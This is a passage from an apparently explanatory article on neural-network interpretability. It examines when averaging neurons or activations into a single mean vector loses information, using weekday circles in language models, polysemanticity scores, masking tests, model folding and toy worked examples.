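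Averaging the seven groups would keep the core at full strength but reduce a neuron exclusive to one day to a seventh of its weight. Suppose each day had 50 core neurons and 50 exclusive neurons, all with a weight of 1. The average cosine similarity between days would be 0.5, so the mean would keep (1 + 6 × 0.5)/7, or 57%, of the squared length of a single day's vector. Most of that would come from the core, and the mean would favour no particular day.

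To find out what the two kinds of neuron do, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the words "I think that" and amplified either the core or one day's exclusive neurons. They measured the change in each day's logit, the score the model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days, by between 4.7 and 6.0, while amplifying the exclusive neurons had a much more selective effect.

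| Exclusive neurons amplified | Change for the same day | Average change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday | 2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday | 4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday | 1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday | 2.6 | −1.2 |

Each set of exclusive neurons raised its own day, and 40 of the 42 effects on other days were negative. In the other two cases, Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday.

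Averaging the effects of the seven exclusive sets gives a drop of between 0.6 and 1.4 in every day's logit. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that the exclusive neurons suppress day names, even though each set promotes one. Amplifying an average of the neurons themselves could have a different effect, because the later layers aren't linear, but we still expect much of what distinguishes the days to cancel.

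Whether this loss matters depends on what the group is for. The mean would be a reasonable vector for "day of the week" but a poor one for "Tuesday". The evidence for these neurons' effects is fairly narrow, since it comes from one short prompt in one model.

### Averages on a circle

The days of the week are another example of a group whose mean discards the clear arrangement of its members. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, clustered sparse autoencoder features by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations using one cluster at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions from one cluster showed the days in order around a circle. The activations were concentrated at the corners of a heptagon, with almost nothing between them.

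The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component represented intensity, which also determined the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the arrangement as a cone. The mean of seven evenly spaced days lies on the cone's axis, at the centre of the circle. It could still show that the text mentions a day, but not which one.

Averaging only some of the days can be worse, because the result can point to a day outside the group. In a regular heptagon with a radius of 1, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. The mean of Monday and Wednesday has a length of 0.62 in the plane of the circle and points exactly towards Tuesday. Rescaling it to length 1 would give Tuesday's vector.

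This matters more if models use the circle to work out their answers. To test whether they do, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. The researchers then replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's, and set everything outside the circle to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activations. In one layer of Mistral, they also tried positions at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2. The model's preferred answer depended on the angle, which is undefined at the centre of the circle.

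GPT-2 has a circle too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as it would by guessing. A clear arrangement of activations therefore doesn't show that a model can use it for a particular task.

#### Whether the points between days mean anything

If the circle were continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late on Monday, or uncertainty about the day, so an average of the two days would have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" was slightly nearer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly nearer to Tuesday.

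Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week over many prompts and drew a smooth curve through the seven means. They then moved an early layer's activation around the curve in equal steps. The later layers and the model's predictions changed little near each day's mean and rapidly in between, so the model seemed to treat the days as seven separate states. The same movement in a late layer produced a smoother change. A blend of two days may therefore behave like a blend in one layer but not in another.

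The shifts for time of day did occur, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far off the circle, in the direction that separated late from early, changed the prediction by more than an hour.

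An average can describe a state that the model rarely enters. Gupta and colleagues studied uncertainty with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, but each stayed close to the direction of one day or the other. If we averaged the activations for equally likely days, the mean would lie between the two directions, and we might conclude that the model represents a compromise. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by analysing the two clusters separately.

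They acknowledge that days are naturally discrete, so the result may not apply to something like colour. They also treat low sensitivity to small changes as a sign that an activation is normal for the model, though it isn't yet clear how reliable that sign is. The uncertainty experiment doesn't depend on this assumption, because it shows directly where activations occur.

### When the spread is only noise

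In all these examples, the differences between members carry information. If they don't, averaging is exactly what we should do. Suppose every member is the same signal *s* plus its own random error,

*vᵢ* = *s* + *eᵢ*,

where the errors are independent, average zero, and have an expected squared length of *σ*². The error in the mean is (1/*n*) Σ *eᵢ*. When we square this, the products of different errors average zero, leaving *n* terms of *σ*² divided by *n*². The expected squared error is therefore *σ*²/*n*.

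For example, suppose a group has 16 members, the signal has a squared length of 9, and each member's error has an expected squared length of 16. A single member contains more noise than signal, but in the mean the noise falls to 1 while the signal stays at 9. The identity for the squared lengths becomes 25 = 10 + 15, on average, so 60% of the members' squared length is in the spread. This is almost the same share as for the ten vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.3, but here all of the spread is noise, so we can't distinguish the two cases by the size of the spread.

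The errors have to be independent. If the average correlation between them is *ρ*, the expected squared error of the mean is

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*,

which has the same form as the earlier formula for unit vectors. With ten members and *ρ* = 0.3, 37% of the noise remains, and no number of members would reduce it below 30%. If most of the photos in a car group show cars on lawns, for instance, averaging more of them won't remove the grass. It will make the grass look like a stable part of the car vector.

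Gupta and colleagues' experiment with ordinary web text shows that much of a real group's spread can be irrelevant to what the group represents. They collected 16-token excerpts that ended with the name of a day. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from their mean, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

The researchers then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the mean of the seven versions. This removed whatever the preceding text had added to all of them equally. The typical distance fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven clear clusters. Measured by squared distance, the within-group spread fell from about 0.42 to 0.05, so nearly 90% of it came from context that shifted all the days together.

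Averaging over many varied excerpts removes this context. That loses little if the goal is a vector for Monday, but it discards the information needed to study how the preceding text affects the model. The experiment also used a mean for a different purpose, subtracting it to make differences easier to see.

### Cluster means as features

Another way to judge how much survives averaging is to treat cluster means as features. In an informal experiment, a researcher did this with one million activation vectors from the residual stream at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He subtracted their overall mean, scaled each vector to length 1, and used k-means to sort them into 64 clusters. He then repeatedly split the clusters in two to produce 2,048. Even the first 64 included recognisable categories, such as adjectives, place names and drug codes.

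To measure how coherent the clusters were, he showed a language model two sets of 20 text excerpts, one drawn from a single cluster and the other with each excerpt from a different cluster. The model identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% in the same test with features from a sparse autoencoder.

The sampling in this comparison strongly favours the clusters. With 64 clusters, each cluster's 20 excerpts were the closest to its mean out of about 161,000 candidates. The autoencoder had 65,536 features and a smaller sample of text, which left about 39 candidates per feature, so the 20 excerpts for each feature included many weak activations. The researcher acknowledges this explanation. The test also provides little evidence about what the means lose, because it leaves out nearly all the members far from them.

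He also tested whether the means affect the model's output by replacing the activation at the last token of a prompt. The new activation had the direction of a cluster's mean and the same distance from the overall mean as the original. After "import java", the original model continued with a Java package whose name begins with "java". With the mean of a cluster for "org" in package names, it continued with one that begins with "org". In another prompt, that stopped mid-sentence, the mean of a cluster for full stops made the model start a new sentence.

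These examples show that a cluster's mean can act like a typical member. But there are only two examples, and we have no success rate across many clusters. Each cluster also represents a specific token, so we would expect its members to have a lot in common.

A coherent cluster can still combine several features. The experiment produced separate clusters for the word "in" after a verb, in medical texts, and at the start of a sentence. The mean of the medical cluster would presumably represent both the word and the medical subject, without showing which part of the vector represents each.

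*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2, and most of the clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. But the paper also warns that something with one meaning at one level of description may be a combination of features at a lower level, and that clustering doesn't separate these.

The number of clusters needed can therefore grow very quickly. If a layer represented ten words and ten subjects independently, describing every combination would take 100 clusters, each with its own mean, but only 20 directions if the model added a word direction to a subject direction. The means could all be accurate, but we would have to compare many of them to discover that the direction for one subject, such as medicine, appears in ten.

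## Testing a group and its vector

Reporting a group of car neurons and its mean vector usually involves three claims: that the behaviours in the group form a cluster, that the network relies on these neurons, and that the vector can stand for the group's members. Each claim needs its own test, because evidence for one is little evidence for the others. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a clear circle but can barely do arithmetic with them, so a real cluster may not matter for a particular task. When Shafran and colleagues amplified weekday neurons, the model's output changed, but the neurons' mean vector couldn't distinguish Tuesday from Friday.

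### Whether the clusters are real

A clustering algorithm finds clusters in any data, so a silhouette score means little until we know what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. The usual control is shuffled data. In a table with one row per neuron and one column per photo, we shuffle each row separately. Every neuron keeps its own set of activations, but the activations in a column no longer come from the same photo. We then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the number of clusters, on many shuffled tables. If *b* of *M* shuffled tables score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

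*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*M* + 1),

so if none of 99 shuffled tables matches the real score, *p* = 0.01.

A low p-value shows only that the real data have some structure that shuffling removes, and that structure may not be clusters. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, spread evenly from 0 to 10. The photos then lie evenly along a diagonal line, and cutting it in half gives the silhouette of about 0.63 mentioned earlier. After shuffling, the photos fill a square, and cutting the square in half gives less than 0.4. The real data score higher only because the neurons are correlated. A stricter control draws artificial points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real data. Its silhouette here is about 0.55, which is still below 0.63, so even this control would wrongly suggest clusters.

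Held-out inputs can expose such cases. We form clusters from half of the photos, keep the centres fixed, and assign each remaining photo to its nearest centre. If the clusters are real, few of the new photos should fall midway between two centres. On the diagonal line, the centres are at activations of 2.5 and 7.5, and 20% of the new photos lie between 4 and 6.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses newly generated images instead. After clustering a neuron's top patches, the method matches each cluster with short descriptions and generates images from them. The activation rate is the share of these images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original photos do. One neuron in ResNet18 had a rate of 0.98 for curly, dense coats but only 0.26 for small, round beards, although both descriptions came from its top images. The lower rate is still far above the 0.01 expected from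 ordinary photos, so the second description may partly describe what activates the neuron.

In ResNet50, the average rate was 86.3% with the full method, 81.5% without clustering and 72.9% without verification. But verification discards descriptions with below-average rates, so it would raise the average whether or not the remaining descriptions were right. The image generator can also cause low rates. The average was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite photos, which look quite unlike the generated pictures, and 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. High rates don't show that two clusters are separate, because two descriptions of the same behaviour could both have high rates.

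### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to build the comparison with chance into a single score. Their index measures how clearly a neuron's strongest inputs divide into clusters with different meanings. They applied it to two late stages of ResNet50, called layer3 and layer4, using photos from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches with the highest activations and converted them into vectors with CLIP. They then calculated three scores:

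- Separability, *S*, is the best average silhouette when k-means divides the patches into two, three, four or five clusters. Negative values count as zero.
- Class alignment, *Q*, measures how well the clusters match the classes of the photos. It equals 2*I*/(*H*₁ + *H*₂), where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the entropies of the classes and the clusters, and *I* is the information that each gives about the other. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.
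- Distinctness, *D*, measures how easily CLIP can name each cluster. It compares the cluster's mean vector with 1,602 phrases, subtracts the second-best similarity from the best, and averages the result over the clusters.

Class alignment favours narrow behaviours. Suppose 25 patches show cats from five classes and 25 show cars from five others. Dividing them perfectly into cats and cars gives a *Q* of only 0.46, because knowing that a patch shows a cat leaves five possible classes. The distinctness formula never compares one cluster with another, so two clusters that both match "dog" much better than any other phrase would score highly even though they have the same name.

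The three scores have different scales, and each can be positive by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore calculate each one 20 times on randomised data, find the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the results, and convert the real score *X* into

*X̂* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*X* − *μ*)/*σ*)).

A score at chance becomes 0.5, and a score two standard deviations above chance becomes 0.88. The index is the product *Ŝ* × *Q̂* × *D̂*, so it is about 0.125 for a neuron with no structure and approaches 1 for a neuron that scores high on all three. Multiplying is meant to require all three kinds of evidence, but a score at chance only halves the product. A neuron with values of 1, 1 and 0.5 therefore gets 0.5, which is higher than the 0.42 for a neuron with 0.75 on all three.

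#### Results by depth

The table shows how well the index and its parts distinguished real neurons from randomised data. Each figure is the probability that a real neuron scores higher than a randomised one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| Separability only | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Class alignment only | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Distinctness only | 0.820 | 0.874 |

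Gupta and Kumar give the full index in layer4 as 0.599 in one place and about 0.99 in their introduction, so 0.599 is probably a mistake.

A separability figure of 1.000 can't come from the procedure Gupta and Kumar describe. They randomise the data by rotating all of a neuron's patch vectors together. A rotation doesn't change the distances between patches, so it doesn't change the silhouette, apart from small differences caused by the random starting points of k-means. Real and rotated data should therefore be almost impossible to tell apart, and the figure should be close to 0.5. Either they used a different procedure or the figure is wrong, and an error in the figure would also affect the full index.

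The control for class alignment shuffles the cluster labels among a neuron's patches. This control is too easy to beat because CLIP tends to put photos of the same class together no matter which neuron selected them. Fifty patches chosen at random would probably also pass, so they would be a better control.

Neurons in layer4 scored higher than those in layer3, with a median above layer3's 75th percentile. High-scoring neurons in layer3 tended to respond to textures and patterns, such as fur, stripes and latticework, while those in layer4 responded to things like dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth.

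But two of the three parts depend on names. Class alignment uses class labels, and distinctness uses phrases based on 267 concepts, 200 of which are class names. A neuron for stripes and latticework is just as polysemantic as one for dog faces and wheels, but it would probably score lower on both parts. The layers could differ only because later neurons respond to things that are easier to name.

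The index is also too unstable to rank individual neurons reliably. The ranking from 40 patches per neuron had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original ranking from 50, and the ranking from 10 patches had a correlation of 0.21. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with another version gave a correlation of 0.21 for distinctness. Most high-scoring neurons in layer4 had two or three clusters, but the method doesn't test whether a neuron has only one.

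#### Swapping image patches

To test whether the clusters contain what activates a neuron, Gupta and Kumar chose ten high-scoring neurons in layer4. For each, they took an image, replaced the patch that activated the neuron most, and measured the change in activation.

| Change to the image | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | Rose by 0.15 on average, relative to its typical range |
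| Patch from the neuron's other cluster | Fell significantly |
| Patch from an unrelated neuron | Fell significantly |
| Patch from the same cluster, placed elsewhere | Almost no change at the original position |
| Change to a different part of the image | No similar increase |

The first row differed significantly from each of the others (*p* < 0.05). This is good evidence that patches from a cluster activate the neuron in new surroundings, at least when they replace a similar patch.

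It is surprising, though, that activation fell when a patch was replaced with one from the neuron's other cluster, since both clusters come from the neuron's 50 strongest patches. One high-scoring neuron, for example, had a cluster of column-like shapes and a cluster of foliage. If it responds to both, replacing a column with foliage should leave it active. Gupta and Kumar take the fall in activation as evidence that a neuron is tuned to a particular cluster, but this seems to count against the neuron being polysemantic. Perhaps foliage in a picture of columns lacks the surroundings that helped to activate the neuron in the original photo. Pasting both kinds of patch onto a plain background would help to test this. Repeating the experiment with low-scoring neurons would also help to show whether a high index predicts the result.

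### Whether the group matters to the network

Cao and colleagues tested whether the neurons NeurFlow selects matter in two ways. Masking sets the selected neurons to zero, while retaining sets all the others to zero. If the selected neurons matter, accuracy should fall sharply under masking but not under retaining. The researchers ran both tests on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet for 50 random classes, selecting 4, 8 or 16 neurons for each target neuron. They changed either a single layer or every layer from the classifier down to a chosen one, and compared the results with those for equal numbers of random neurons.

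Masking the selected neurons consistently reduced accuracy more than masking random ones. The difference was greatest in layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where accuracy fell almost to zero with the selected neurons masked but barely changed with random ones masked. Retaining the selected neurons preserved much more accuracy than retaining random ones, although the results were less stable with smaller selections. In a follow-up with ten classes, selecting 20 or 24 neurons gave similar results, with negligible loss of accuracy.

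Cao and colleagues also checked whether NeurFlow had missed important neurons by retaining 50% more neurons, chosen with another method's importance scores. The extra neurons made almost no difference in ResNet50. In GoogLeNet, they improved performance by 25% in the most demanding case, which retained neurons down to layer 5b. Cao and colleagues conclude that a large enough selection is complete. This seems reasonable for ResNet50 but too strong for GoogLeNet.

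All these experiments test which neurons NeurFlow selected, not how it grouped them. They mask or retain every selected neuron at once, so the accuracies would be the same however we grouped them. Random neurons are also a weak control, because many barely respond to the class, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. Neurons about as active as the selected ones would be a fairer comparison.

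#### The groups for "bee"

A smaller experiment does test particular groups. Kim and colleagues (2024) used automatically generated captions to argue that ResNet50 relies on flower petals to recognise bees. Captions can show that petals and the prediction "bee" occur together, but not that petals cause the prediction. When Cao and colleagues masked NeurFlow's groups for pink petals and green backgrounds in images the network had wrongly classified as bees, the probabilities changed drastically and the network no longer predicted "bee". Masking random neurons had a negligible effect.

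The changed predictions alone are weak evidence for the grouping. NeurFlow selected all these neurons for their influence on "bee", so masking any few of them might have changed the prediction. Cao and colleagues therefore also looked for the images whose "bee" score fell most when they masked each group. These images contained petals for the petal group and green backgrounds for the green-background group. This is better evidence, because each group had a different effect that matched its supposed concept. A stricter control would randomly assign the selected neurons to groups of the same sizes. If the images most affected by masking these random groups also had clear themes, the original grouping would explain little of the result.

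Cao and colleagues also compared NeurFlow with NeuCEPT, another method for finding important neurons. They took 16 neurons from each method, grouped them in the same way, and masked each method's two highest-scoring groups for a misclassified image. For the classes "bald eagle" and "great white shark", masking NeurFlow's groups, which contained fewer neurons, changed the probabilities substantially, while masking NeuCEPT's groups had no effect. For "bee", masking either method's groups changed the prediction. Because the grouping was the same, this mainly shows a difference in which neurons the methods select.

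#### Selective damage

Ideally, masking a cat group would make the network worse at recognising cats but not cars. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* gives an example with a single neuron in ResNet50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Setting it to zero reduced accuracy mainly for cats and their relatives.

Groups of polysemantic neurons can't usually be this selective. The cat group (P and Q) shares P with the car group, so masking the cat group would also halve the activation of a later car neuron that adds P and R. This damage to car recognition wouldn't show that the cat group is wrong. DUNE's subunits could largely avoid the problem, because we can set the cat part of P to zero and keep the car part.

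If masking a group has no effect, the group may still be involved. Another group might also detect cats, so the network still works without P and Q. Masking both groups together would reveal this.

### Whether the vector can stand for its members

Masking shows what happens when a group disappears, but not whether its average can do the members' work. To test that, we can replace each member with what the group predicts for it and measure how much the network's output changes. No study seems to have run this substitution test on neuron groups formed for interpretation. For a group of neurons, it could work like this:

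1. Use one set of inputs to find each neuron's mean activation *mᵢ* and standard deviation *sᵢ*.
2. On new inputs, express the activation of every other member *j* as (*aⱼ* − *mⱼ*)/*sⱼ*, the number of standard deviations above its mean. Average these to get *g*, and predict neuron *i*'s activation as *mᵢ* + *sᵢg*.
3. Replace all the members' activations with their predictions, run the rest of the network, and measure the change in its output, for example with KL divergence.
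4. Repeat this with random groups of the same size, made up of neurons that are about as active as the real members.

The test leaves each neuron out of its own prediction because, in a small group, the neuron's own activation would otherwise contribute much of that prediction. Replacing every member with its mean activation *mᵢ*, which contains no information about the current input, gives a useful baseline. Suppose this replacement changes the output by 0.8, using predictions from random groups changes it by 0.7, and using predictions from the real group changes it by 0.2. The real group then predicts most of what the network uses from its members, and random groups predict very little.

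If the members are vectors for a whole layer, as in NeurFlow, we can replace the layer's activation vector with the group vector on inputs that show each member's behaviour. The earlier Qwen experiment did something similar with cluster means on two prompts, but did not compare them with random clusters.

Whether the mean can replace a group's neurons depends on which inputs we test. In the first example, A, B and C have activations of 8, 7 and 6 for one car photo. Replacing all three with their plain mean, 7, leaves their sum at 21, so the later car neuron that adds them isn't affected. But suppose another neuron detects cats by computing ReLU(A − B). When A responds to the cat photo, the cat neuron's activation is 9. Replacing A, B and C with their mean makes A and B equal, so that activation falls to 0. It therefore makes sense to start with inputs that show the shared behaviour, then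 test others to see whether the neurons are interchangeable more generally.

#### Evidence from compression

Model folding, a method for compressing networks, is close to a substitution test. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*. They use k-means to cluster neurons with similar weights, then give every neuron in a cluster the cluster's mean weights.

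Folding reduces the variance of activations, just as averaging reduces correlated noise. If four neurons each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of 0.5, their mean has a variance of 0.625. Multiplying the mean by 1/√0.625 ≈ 1.26 would restore the variance to 1. The loss of variance can build up over several layers and make a folded network much less accurate, and Wang and colleagues found that folding worked best when the variance stayed close to its original level. Averaging also shrinks the predictions in a substitution test, so the test is worth running both with and without rescaling.

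In *Cut Less, Fold More*, Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared folding with deleting the neurons that had the smallest weights. Across more than 1,000 trained image networks, folding usually preserved more accuracy, especially at moderate to high compression. They also compressed the MLP layers of 18 language models with 60 million parameters each and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Folding gave the lower perplexity in 16 models at 20% compression and in 15 at 50%. In one model, folding raised perplexity from 29.8 to 46.6 at 20% compression and to 165 at 50%, while deletion raised it to 56.2 and 353. Cluster means were clearly better than deletion in this model, but still a poor substitute for half of its neurons.

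Replacing a cluster's neurons with their mean can work better than deleting them even if they don't share a function. Deleting *n* neurons changes their weights by a total squared distance of *n* times their mean squared length. Replacing them with their mean changes the weights by *n* times their mean squared distance from that mean, which can't be larger. The mean is therefore at least as close to the original weights as zero is, even for neurons with nothing in common. Saukh and colleagues use this in a proof that merging all the deleted neurons into one extra neuron never approximates the weights worse than deletion does. Kuniya and Ohkubo also compared merging with deletion. Testing for a shared function still requires a comparison with random groups of the same size.

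*Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes between the error caused by deleting neurons and the "blurring" caused by merging them. Clustering allows a trade-off between the two, and in a small network trained on MNIST it did much better than either deletion alone or deletion followed by merging. In the larger image network VGG11, blurring seemed less harmful than deletion, so clustering had a smaller advantage. For interpretation, the equivalent of deletion is leaving an unusual neuron out of a group, which may be better than letting it blur the group's mean.

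### Cheaper checks

A few calculations on the members alone can reveal common problems before we run the network again. We can start with the cosine similarity between each member and the mean of the others, since including the member in the mean would raise the similarity. A low value for one member suggests that it doesn't belong in the group, while low values for all members suggest that the mean doesn't represent any of them.

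*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar check before merging two neurons. It subtracts each neuron's mean activation and requires the cosine similarity of the results, which equals the neurons' correlation, to pass a threshold. It also requires the two neurons' activation profiles to differ on no more than a small percentage of inputs. This second condition helps because a few very strong activations can produce a high correlation between neurons that otherwise behave differently.

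The within-group spread has no natural cutoff, so we can compare it with the spread of random groups of the same size. To see whether the group contains two clusters, we can plot each member's position along the first principal component and look for a gap. If we find one, we should check that it appears again on held-out inputs.

The right alternative to a single mean depends on what these checks show:

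| Finding | What to use |
|---|---|
| The members form several clusters | One mean per cluster |
| The members vary continuously | The mean and a few directions of variation |
| The members differ in where they respond within an image | Feature maps before pooling |
| The mean resembles no member | A medoid |
| Shuffled data cluster just as well | No group |

When members vary continuously, we can approximate each one as *vᵢ* ≈ *m* + *t*₁*u*₁ + *t*₂*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the first two principal components and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the member's positions along them. These components span a subspace, which can preserve an arrangement such as the circle of weekdays. If two dimensions aren't enough, we can add more until results on the substitution test stop improving for new inputs.

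The same object can appear in different places, so we may need to align unpooled feature maps at their highest activation before comparing them. If a group's members are similar but their average is unrealistic, as with the helices, a medoid is a suitable summary. It wouldn't help with two clusters, because it would represent one and ignore the other. If shuffled data cluster as well as the real data, changing the summary won't help, and it is better to describe the neurons separately.

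### From one mean to two

Suppose a method puts six behaviours in a group called "dog heads". The table gives invented vectors for a layer with three neurons, one that responds to fur and two that respond to snouts pointing left or right.

| Behaviour | Fur | Left snout | Right snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
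| Mean | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each behaviour has a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.76 with the mean of the other five, and the spread is 18.7, or 35% of the mean squared length. The first principal component runs from right-facing to left-facing heads, and the behaviours' positions along it are about −4.9, −4.2, −3.5, 3.5, 4.2 and 4.9. The large gap in the middle suggests two clusters, which the cosine similarities don't reveal.

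To check this, we can recalculate the six vectors from new photos and see whether the behaviours split into the same two groups of three. There are only ten such splits, so a random one would match the original 10% of the time. It would be better to repeat the check with several sets of photos.

If the clusters hold up, we can replace the single mean with (4, 6, 0) for left-facing heads and (4, 0, 6) for right-facing ones. The spread falls from 18.7 to 0.7. Every other way of dividing the behaviours into two groups of three leaves a spread between 15 and 18, so having two means instead of one doesn't explain the drop by itself.

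Finally, we can substitute the means for the original vectors. Suppose a neuron in the next layer detects left-facing dogs by computing ReLU(left snout − right snout). Its activations for the first three behaviours are 5, 6 and 7. The single mean gives 0, so the neuron no longer detects these dogs, while the mean for left-facing heads gives 6. A neuron that detects dogs facing either way by adding the two snout activations would get 6 with any of the three means. The single mean would therefore be good enough for studying how the network recognises dogs, but not how it recognises which way they are facing.
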